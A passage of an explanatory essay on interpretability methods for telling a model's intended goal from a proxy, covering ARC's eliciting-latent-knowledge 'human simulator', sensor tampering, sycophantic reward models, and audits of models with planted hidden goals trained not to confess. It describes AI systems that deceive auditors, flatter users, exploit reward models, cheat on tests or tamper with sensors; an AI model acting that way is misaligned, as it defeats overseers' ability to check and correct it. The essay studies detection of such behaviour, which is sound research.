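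A better test, known as Rabin–Miller, checks the intermediate powers. For a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 can't be prime.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to look inside a network, because the intermediate steps revealed information that was missing from the result. But somebody had to invent the better test, and ARC points out that people had Fermat's test for many years before that. ARC also sees no obvious way to turn Fermat's test into the better one automatically. A judge of features could similarly have a feature that means "everything looks fine" and no method yet for splitting it in two.

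ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. But it sees only about a 20% chance that a precise version of the hopeful claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. ARC argues that if there is no efficient way to recognise tampering, interpretability won't help, however well somebody understands the model.

The second charge would fully apply in that situation. In some sense the model wouldn't represent whether the diamond was safe, so it would have no separate feature for real safety that a judge could keep. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, and it accepts that a strange counterexample may interest mainly theorists. Its argument is no reason to expect this situation with an ordinary camera and classifier.

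### What is true and what smart people believe

The fourth pair is the hardest. ARC described a version of it in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. The report's example also uses a vault with a diamond. One network predicts what the camera will show. A second part, the reporter, reads that network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

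This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and reports that. Both give the same answer when the person would be right. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

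A few wrong labels make the problem worse than ambiguous data alone would. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get 20 wrong because the camera footage is misleading. The direct translator's answers differ from those 20 labels, so it scores 99.8%, while the human simulator repeats the people's mistakes and scores 100%. If training favors either one, it will favor the human simulator.

The judge of a feature has the same problem. An SAE might find one feature that is active on true statements and another that is active on statements that smart people believe. Suppose the judge is a smart person who, out of 10,000 statements, is wrong about the same 20 as everybody else. If she reads ten statements chosen at random, there is only a 2% chance that they include any of those 20, so the two features will most likely look identical to her.

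If she reads all 10,000, she will find that one feature matches her idea of truth every time and that the other seems to go wrong 20 times. She would probably label the first "true statements" and the second "true statements, with some errors". If she could keep only one, she would keep the first, which is the wrong one. So all three charges apply, and more evidence of the same kind would only make her more confident.

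Marks concedes most of this. He expects extracting and ranking the features to mostly work, though he worries that SAEs miss part of what a model computes. He then expects interpreting the features and picking out the suspicious ones to fail completely. He thinks there is a good chance that the method would only replace the problem of telling a good classifier from a bad one with the equally hard problem of telling desired features from undesired ones.

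His defence of the pronoun verdicts doesn't help here either. It relied on the rival description being far-fetched, but a feature that represents what somebody believes is not far-fetched. In an exchange reproduced on Marks's comments page, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that it seems useful for a language model to represent what is "true according to Alice". That sounds right, because a model that predicts text has to predict what mistaken people will write. Shah contrasts this with a really crazy feature that is active when a statement is true or mentions a banana, but not both.

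Marks agrees, and says that features like "true according to Alice" seem potentially manageable, while arbitrary combinations of other features would be totally unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no properties can form more than a million such combinations, too many for any judge to go through. If networks mostly stick to sensible features, a judge could at least hope to have both "true" and "true according to smart people" on her list, though she would still have to tell which was which.

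### Can features be easier to judge than behaviour?

People interpret features by looking at inputs and outputs, which is also how they judge a whole model's behaviour, so it's reasonable to ask why interpreting features should be any easier. Marks says this objection seems exactly right for truth and human belief, but he doesn't accept it as a general rule and offers SHIFT as a counterexample. On the ambiguous biographies, a classifier for gender and a classifier for profession give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour, but judging the features was trivial.

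He is right about that experiment because a classifier gives one answer per biography, while its features show some of the steps that led to the answer. If the proxy needs a step that the goal doesn't, that step can be visible even when the answers are identical. For example, a gender classifier has to detect something like women's names or female pronouns, which a profession classifier doesn't need.

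For any pair of goal and proxy, it helps to ask whether pursuing the proxy requires the model to represent something the goal doesn't need, and whether a judge would recognise that thing if she saw it. The answer to both questions is yes for gender and probably yes for the camera, subject to the doubts above. It's much less clear for human belief, though one commenter on Marks's post had a suggestion.

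Dearnaley proposes looking for a feature that represents how smart the person asking the question is. It would be a warning sign if the classifier used that feature to decide what answer to give, but fine if it used the feature to decide how to phrase the answer. This is a good idea because the truth doesn't depend on who is asking, and a judge could see the problem without knowing any difficult truths herself.

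It would catch a human simulator that adjusts its answers to the person asking. A simulator that always models the same smart person would need no information about the asker, so it would have no such feature. Dearnaley's distinction between deciding and phrasing also means that the judge would have to find the feature and then trace its effects further on in the model, as with the photograph in front of the camera. Marks himself hopes for descriptions based on a feature's role among other features as well as its inputs and outputs.

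An honest model would probably also have many features about human error. It needs them to explain a common misconception or to guess what a confused customer meant. A judge who removed every feature related to people's beliefs could make the model worse at talking to people without changing its answers to factual questions.

### Sycophancy and correctness in a reward model

The most practical version of the fourth pair comes up in chatbot training. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between replies, then use its scores to train the chatbot. People tend to prefer correct replies, but they may also prefer replies that flatter or agree with them. A reward model could therefore learn either correctness or sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

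The paper on SHIFT suggested using the method here. The critics who later showed that deleting gendered words works about as well also liked the idea. They wanted someone to find the features that most affect a reward model's scores, remove or weaken the irrelevant ones, and see whether the result was less sycophantic. They hadn't seen anyone try this and knew of no research on separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model. Researchers had practised on pairs such as a review's sentiment and the kind of product it was about, which are very different from the distinctions that matter for safety.

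A published attempt at exactly this is still hard to find. The closest of the methods already described is self-regularisation, which made a classifier slightly better at predicting which of two replies people prefer. But the test labels were people's preferences, so a classifier that had stopped rewarding flattery would have been marked wrong in every case where flattery had swayed the raters. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method separates approval from correctness.

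Researchers at Anthropic, including Marks, took a different approach to sycophancy. They deliberately trained a language model to exploit fictional errors in reward models, partly by teaching it about those errors, and then tested ways of uncovering this objective. Marks says the training data's explicit discussion of AI systems with this objective was plausibly quite important for all the auditing techniques they used. A model that has read about its own proxy goal probably represents it in a form that people can recognise, but a model that learned from millions of ratings to seek approval might not. The experiment also concerned a language model's aims, so the researchers did not have to sort a reward model's features into sycophantic and correct ones.

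A judge's accuracy probably depends on the kind of sycophancy. Like gendered pronouns, compliments and phrases such as "you're absolutely right" are easy to spot, and most people would agree that they don't make a reply more correct. A feature for repeating the user's political opinions might be almost as easy to judge. A feature for confident, well-organised, wrong answers is much more like the feature for what smart people believe, because the judge might herself find those answers convincing.

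The third charge is also a matter of degree, because the judge can be harder to fool than the raters. Suppose the raters had two minutes per reply and approved a wrong answer in 5% of replies. A judge with an afternoon per reply might miss the error in only 1%, all of them replies that also fooled the raters. She could then tell "correct" from "approved by the raters" in four out of five of the cases where they differ, which may well be enough for her to remove the right feature. But she couldn't tell a feature for "would still convince someone after an afternoon's work" from a feature for correctness.

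## What independent evidence can test a verdict?

The most direct test of a verdict is to run the repaired model on labelled disambiguating data. Marks and colleagues did this with their balanced biographies, and the results confirmed that their judges had rejected the right kind of features. But anyone who has such data hardly needs a judge, because they could train a new classifier on it or use the labels to choose the features, as in the feature skyline. The checking problem is that a judge is most useful where these labels don't exist, so nobody can check her verdict against them.

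Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described a similar difficulty in physics and called it the experimenters' regress. In the 1970s, physicists disagreed about whether Joseph Weber's detectors had picked up gravitational waves. To tell whether a detector was good, they had to know whether there were any waves to detect, which they could only find out with a good detector. People who repair networks have one advantage, because they can plant an unwanted cue in a network and see whether a judge finds it. Physicists couldn't send a gravitational wave of known strength through a detector. But people who repair networks also have to work out what someone wants, such as what the shop's managers mean by "complaint", and no measurement can settle that. The existence of gravitational waves didn't depend on what anyone wanted.

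### Inputs on which two classifiers disagree

Unlabelled inputs are usually easier to get than labelled ones. The shop's engineer could run the original and repaired classifiers on next month's emails and read only those they classify differently. If there are 30 such emails, and 28 carry the phone signature but contain no complaint, she knows the repair did roughly what the judge intended. If most of the 30 were about late deliveries, she would suspect that a bad description had led the judge to remove something useful.

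This is the relaxed version of Marks's problem. If the engineer finds no such emails, they can create some, for example with minimal edits like those in UNMASK.

The comparison can't show that the judge's intention was right, and it misses any cue that both classifiers still use. In the shop, anyone who reads the 28 emails can see that they are enquiries, so reading them is enough to label them. Reading wouldn't settle a disagreement between a classifier for truth and one for what smart people believe, because a smart reader would wrongly side with the second.

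### What a feature is connected to

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as a set of features and their connections. A feature's place in a circuit can show how the network uses it. An engineer who finds a feature for coins in a CoinRun agent could ablate it and see which later features change. If a feature for "the end of the level is near" gets weaker, the agent is probably using the coin as a landmark.

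Connections to other features might separate two features that are active on nearly all the same statements. For example, a feature for what smart people believe should depend on features for who is speaking and what they have read. A feature for truth should matter more when the model predicts what a computer program will print, because the output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This is a conjecture, and a model could well predict some outputs from what textbooks contain.

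The judge also has to trust the neighbouring features' descriptions, which are based on the same kinds of inputs and outputs. If each description is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten neighbours' descriptions will be right only 11% of the time. Marks and colleagues have catalogued thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviours, but Marks concedes that not all of these behaviours seem real.

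### Proxies that need a camera

Circuits are easier to judge when the proxy requires something plainly suspicious. Marks's favourite case is measurement tampering, in which a system gets good readings by interfering with the sensors, as in the example of the diamond and the camera. He thinks solving it would be almost as useful as solving the general problem of telling truth from human belief. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a measurement tampering benchmark in which researchers get trusted inputs, on which the measurements are correct, and untrusted inputs without labels. Marks considers this a good test for the field of interpretability, because tools that fail it will probably struggle elsewhere.

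A judge has the advantage of being able to name the suspicious concept before she looks inside the network. But the network has to represent tampering in a form that her tools can find, and ARC doubts that it always will.

One of ARC's suggestions is to change the sensors rather than the tools. If fooling the sensors is hard enough, no system will do it by accident. Suppose the vault has a camera, scales and a seal on the door, and a random series of actions has a 10% chance of fooling each of them. If those chances are independent, the series has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling all three. A system that fools sensors that are hard enough to fool must therefore be trying to, and ARC hopes that such a system could also tell tampered readings from genuine ones.

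Sensors don't provide independent evidence if all their readings end up on one computer. As ARC points out, if a "sensor reading" is whatever gets stored in a data centre, a system that took control of the data centre could rewrite every reading at once. Adding another sensor wouldn't help, because its readings would be stored there too.

### Does the circuit survive changes to the data?

Methods for finding circuits can return a different circuit when someone adds or removes a few examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat this instability as a warning sign. They start with photographs of one class, such as "African crocodile", and an existing method that picks the neurons that matter most for it. Then they

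1. delete each photograph with probability 0.6;
2. run the method on the photographs that remain;
3. repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method picks each neuron;
4. keep a neuron if the method picks it more than 95% of the time, and reject it if the method leaves it out more than 95% of the time.

For the neurons in between, the procedure abstains, and the final circuit leaves them out. The decisions on all the others come with a guarantee, which holds with 99.9% confidence. They stay the same if someone makes up to r changes to the photographs, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the threshold (0.95 here),

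r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With these settings the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. To cover five, the engineer would have to delete about 89% of the photographs each time, which leaves too few for the method to use well unless the collection is large. With larger collections, Anani and colleagues covered 59 changes.

They tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes by setting every neuron outside the circuit to zero. The table gives the accuracy for one image classifier, ResNet-101.

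| Photographs | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Objects in unusual conditions (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits for ImageNet were also about half the size of the ordinary ones. But each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100%. This may partly explain why a piece of the model can score 94% where the whole model scores 7%.

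The neurons on which the procedure abstained provide better evidence about spurious features. For the class "digital watch", these mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear near a watch, while the certified neurons responded to dials and watch faces. The researchers compared the two groups themselves, by eye.

Abstaining works only for cues that appear in some photographs and not in others. If the shop's engineer deletes 60% of her emails at random, about 200 complaints remain, and all of them have the phone signature, so a neuron for the signature would pass as easily as a neuron for grievance. Stability is therefore some evidence against an occasional coincidence, but none when the data are completely ambiguous, which is when the judge most needs help.

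### Asking a person a few chosen questions

A researcher can train several rival classifiers and ask a judge to label the examples that would decide between them, instead of asking her about features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method of this kind, called DivDis. In its example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the label of a single photograph of a cow in the desert would show whether to go by the animal or the background. The company Aligned AI had a similar aim in its work on "concept extrapolation", which was to find the different ways a concept could extend beyond its training data.

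DivDis trains one network with two or more "heads", each of which makes its own predictions. All the heads must fit the labels, but their predictions on a separate set of unlabelled data should be statistically independent. If that set has 100 emails, 25 for each combination of grievance and signature, a head that uses the grievance and a head that uses the signature agree on 50 of them, and one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing the other's. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because two heads could make opposite predictions on all 100 emails while both using the signature, one of them in reverse.

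A person then labels the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the researcher keeps the head that best matches those labels. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, all the waterbirds in the labelled training photographs were on water and all the landbirds were on land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst-scoring group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained models. With four labels, it beat two other methods that used 128.

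DivDis did less well at classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, with 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. It also needs unlabelled data in which the two cues predict different labels, and SHIFT was designed for cases where no such data is available. But a commenter on Marks's post suggested combining the methods by using DivDis to sort the SAE features into two clusters, one for gender and one for profession, so that a judge would have to give only one verdict instead of 67.

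#### How many questions does the shop need?

The four rules that fit the shop's 1,000 emails give different answers on two kinds of email that the training set doesn't contain.

| Rule for "complaint" | Grievance, no signature | Signature, no grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | complaint | enquiry |
| Signature | enquiry | complaint |
| Both together | enquiry | enquiry |
| Either one | complaint | complaint |

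Each row is different, so two yes-or-no questions are enough to tell the four rules apart. One question would split them into at most two groups. In general, k yes-or-no questions can separate at most 2ᵏ rules.

Choosing the questions saves a lot of work. If each of the two kinds makes up 1% of new emails and the engineer picks emails at random, she will have to label about 150 on average before she has seen both kinds.

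The number of questions the engineer needs grows quickly with the number of cues. Suppose every complaint also has exclamation marks and no enquiry does. Three cues can combine in eight ways, and the training set contains only two of them. The other six could be labelled in any way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training set, and she needs six questions to find the right one. With ten cues she would need 1,022. But if she assumes that the right rule uses exactly one of the ten cues, she needs only four, because four answers can separate up to 16 rules. Most of that reduction comes from the assumption, and somebody has to decide whether it is reasonable.

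de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, rely on an assumption of this sort. They study networks that learn to act by copying an expert. For example, a network that copies a driver may learn to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on, although the light comes on because the driver is braking. Each of n variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 variables, that is 16,384. The researchers trained one network that can act on any subset of the variables, and asked the expert about situations in which the subsets led to the most different actions. They gave each variable its own score and assumed that the scores add up, so they never had to test every subset.

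This identified the true causes in Hopper and in MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill. A standard method that repeatedly asks the expert for corrections needed hundreds of questions to do as well in MountainCar, and tens of thousands in Hopper. But the variables had to be cleanly separated. When the researchers mixed them together in MountainCar, the average reward after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. An engineer who asked about neurons instead of SAE features would probably have the same problem.

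On Atari games, asking the expert didn't work, but letting the different versions play and comparing their scores did. De Haan and colleagues think asking failed because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. Where people can measure the consequences of actions, those consequences may be a better test than anyone's opinion.

A question about one email is easier to answer than a question about a feature, but the person still has to know the answer. If the engineer shows the shop's managers an email that is full of exclamation marks but states no grievance, they may well disagree again. The questions are even less reliable for distinguishing truth from human belief. Out of 10,000 statements, the method would pick the 20 that smart people get wrong, so a smart person who answered from memory would choose the wrong classifier every time. But she might be able to spend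 a week researching each of those 20, which she couldn't do for all 10,000, and she would need to get only 11 right to choose the better classifier.

### Who grades the steered answers?

Steering tests a feature by changing its strength and observing what the model writes. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used steering on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. Using gradients, much as in SHIFT, they estimated how strongly each SAE feature favoured the misaligned answer, and kept the top 100. They then suppressed each of these features in the misaligned model, or strengthened it in a well-behaved one, and generated new answers.

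Many of the 100 features changed the amount of misalignment by more than random features typically do. The researchers used 148 pairs of answers to repeat the experiment on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

GPT-5 graded the steered answers, using a rubric from earlier work at OpenAI. It also described the top feature as "long-form political argumentation" based on the passages that activated it most, and as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" based on the steered answers. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

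With steering, therefore, a language model judges the text using a definition that people wrote, instead of a person judging the feature. This is an improvement in some ways, because the grader doesn't need to know what any feature means, and people can check its grades on a sample of answers. But the provocative feature makes a model write in an inflammatory style, and GPT-5 might have graded some answers partly on their tone. Testing the grader on disambiguating data too, such as polite answers with dangerous advice and rude answers with good advice, would show how much tone affects its grades.

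The test also measures what a feature causes, but the judge has to decide whether the feature is spurious. A model may need this feature to summarise a heated political debate. The 53% increase shows that too much of the feature is harmful, but not that the model would be better without it.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can check a verdict when they plant the fault themselves, because they know what a judge should find. For example, Anthropic trained a model to exploit fictional errors in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

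People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator questioned a model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right.

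With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many different openings for the target to continue, without using the target's internals. SAEs helped little overall, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with SAEs added. For models that cheated on programming tests, the SAEs found directly relevant features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Like the people who saw heatmaps without being warned about spurious cues, it had the right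 evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis.

The language model that did the checking had an easier task than GPT-5 in the steering experiment, because it only had to decide whether a guess matched a description, not whether a behaviour was bad. However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original Llama model has quirks of its own. If an investigator correctly identified one of those, the test would count it as an error.

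### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

If nobody planted the goal, there is no description to compare the guesses with, so somebody has to check all ten. Even if all ten are false, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an investigator's ten guesses include the right one 58% of the time when there is one. If all ten guesses are false, the chance falls to about 10%. The average success rate across all the tools on the hardest group of models in AuditBench was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would fall only to 16%.

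Nobody knows which rate applies to a real goal, because success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The hardest models had learned from examples of it and had stricter training against confessing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares training methods more systematically, using harmless quirks such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. According to its subtitle, interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology".

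Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, but a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be spread much more widely across them.

If planted goals are easier than real ones, a tool's failures on planted goals should carry over to real goals better than its successes do. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models that follow a planted decision rule, relies on this argument. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of facts, and the researchers know which facts matter. They accept that the setting is unrealistic, but argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder ones.

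That argument assumes that planting the rule did not make the models harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found some evidence that it did. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a different method that does less damage to a model's other abilities. One tool they tested was the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into words. Its results improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from damaged models rather than weak tools.

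The effect doesn't always go in that direction. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a medical question-answering model, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. This racial bias showed more clearly in the activations of models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). A bias about women showed less clearly in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that no single correction would turn a success rate on planted biases into one for real biases.

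Planted goals are also limited to goals that somebody thought of. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in one line, so an investigator can guess it. Testing the hard case, in which the judge shares the mistake, requires a different design. Researchers could train one classifier on school pupils' labels for statements about physics and another on a physicist's labels for the same statements. The pupils would then judge the features of both classifiers, and the physicist would know which verdicts were right. If the pupils could pick out the features that represent pupils' beliefs, that would be some reason to think that experts could do the same for their own mistakes.
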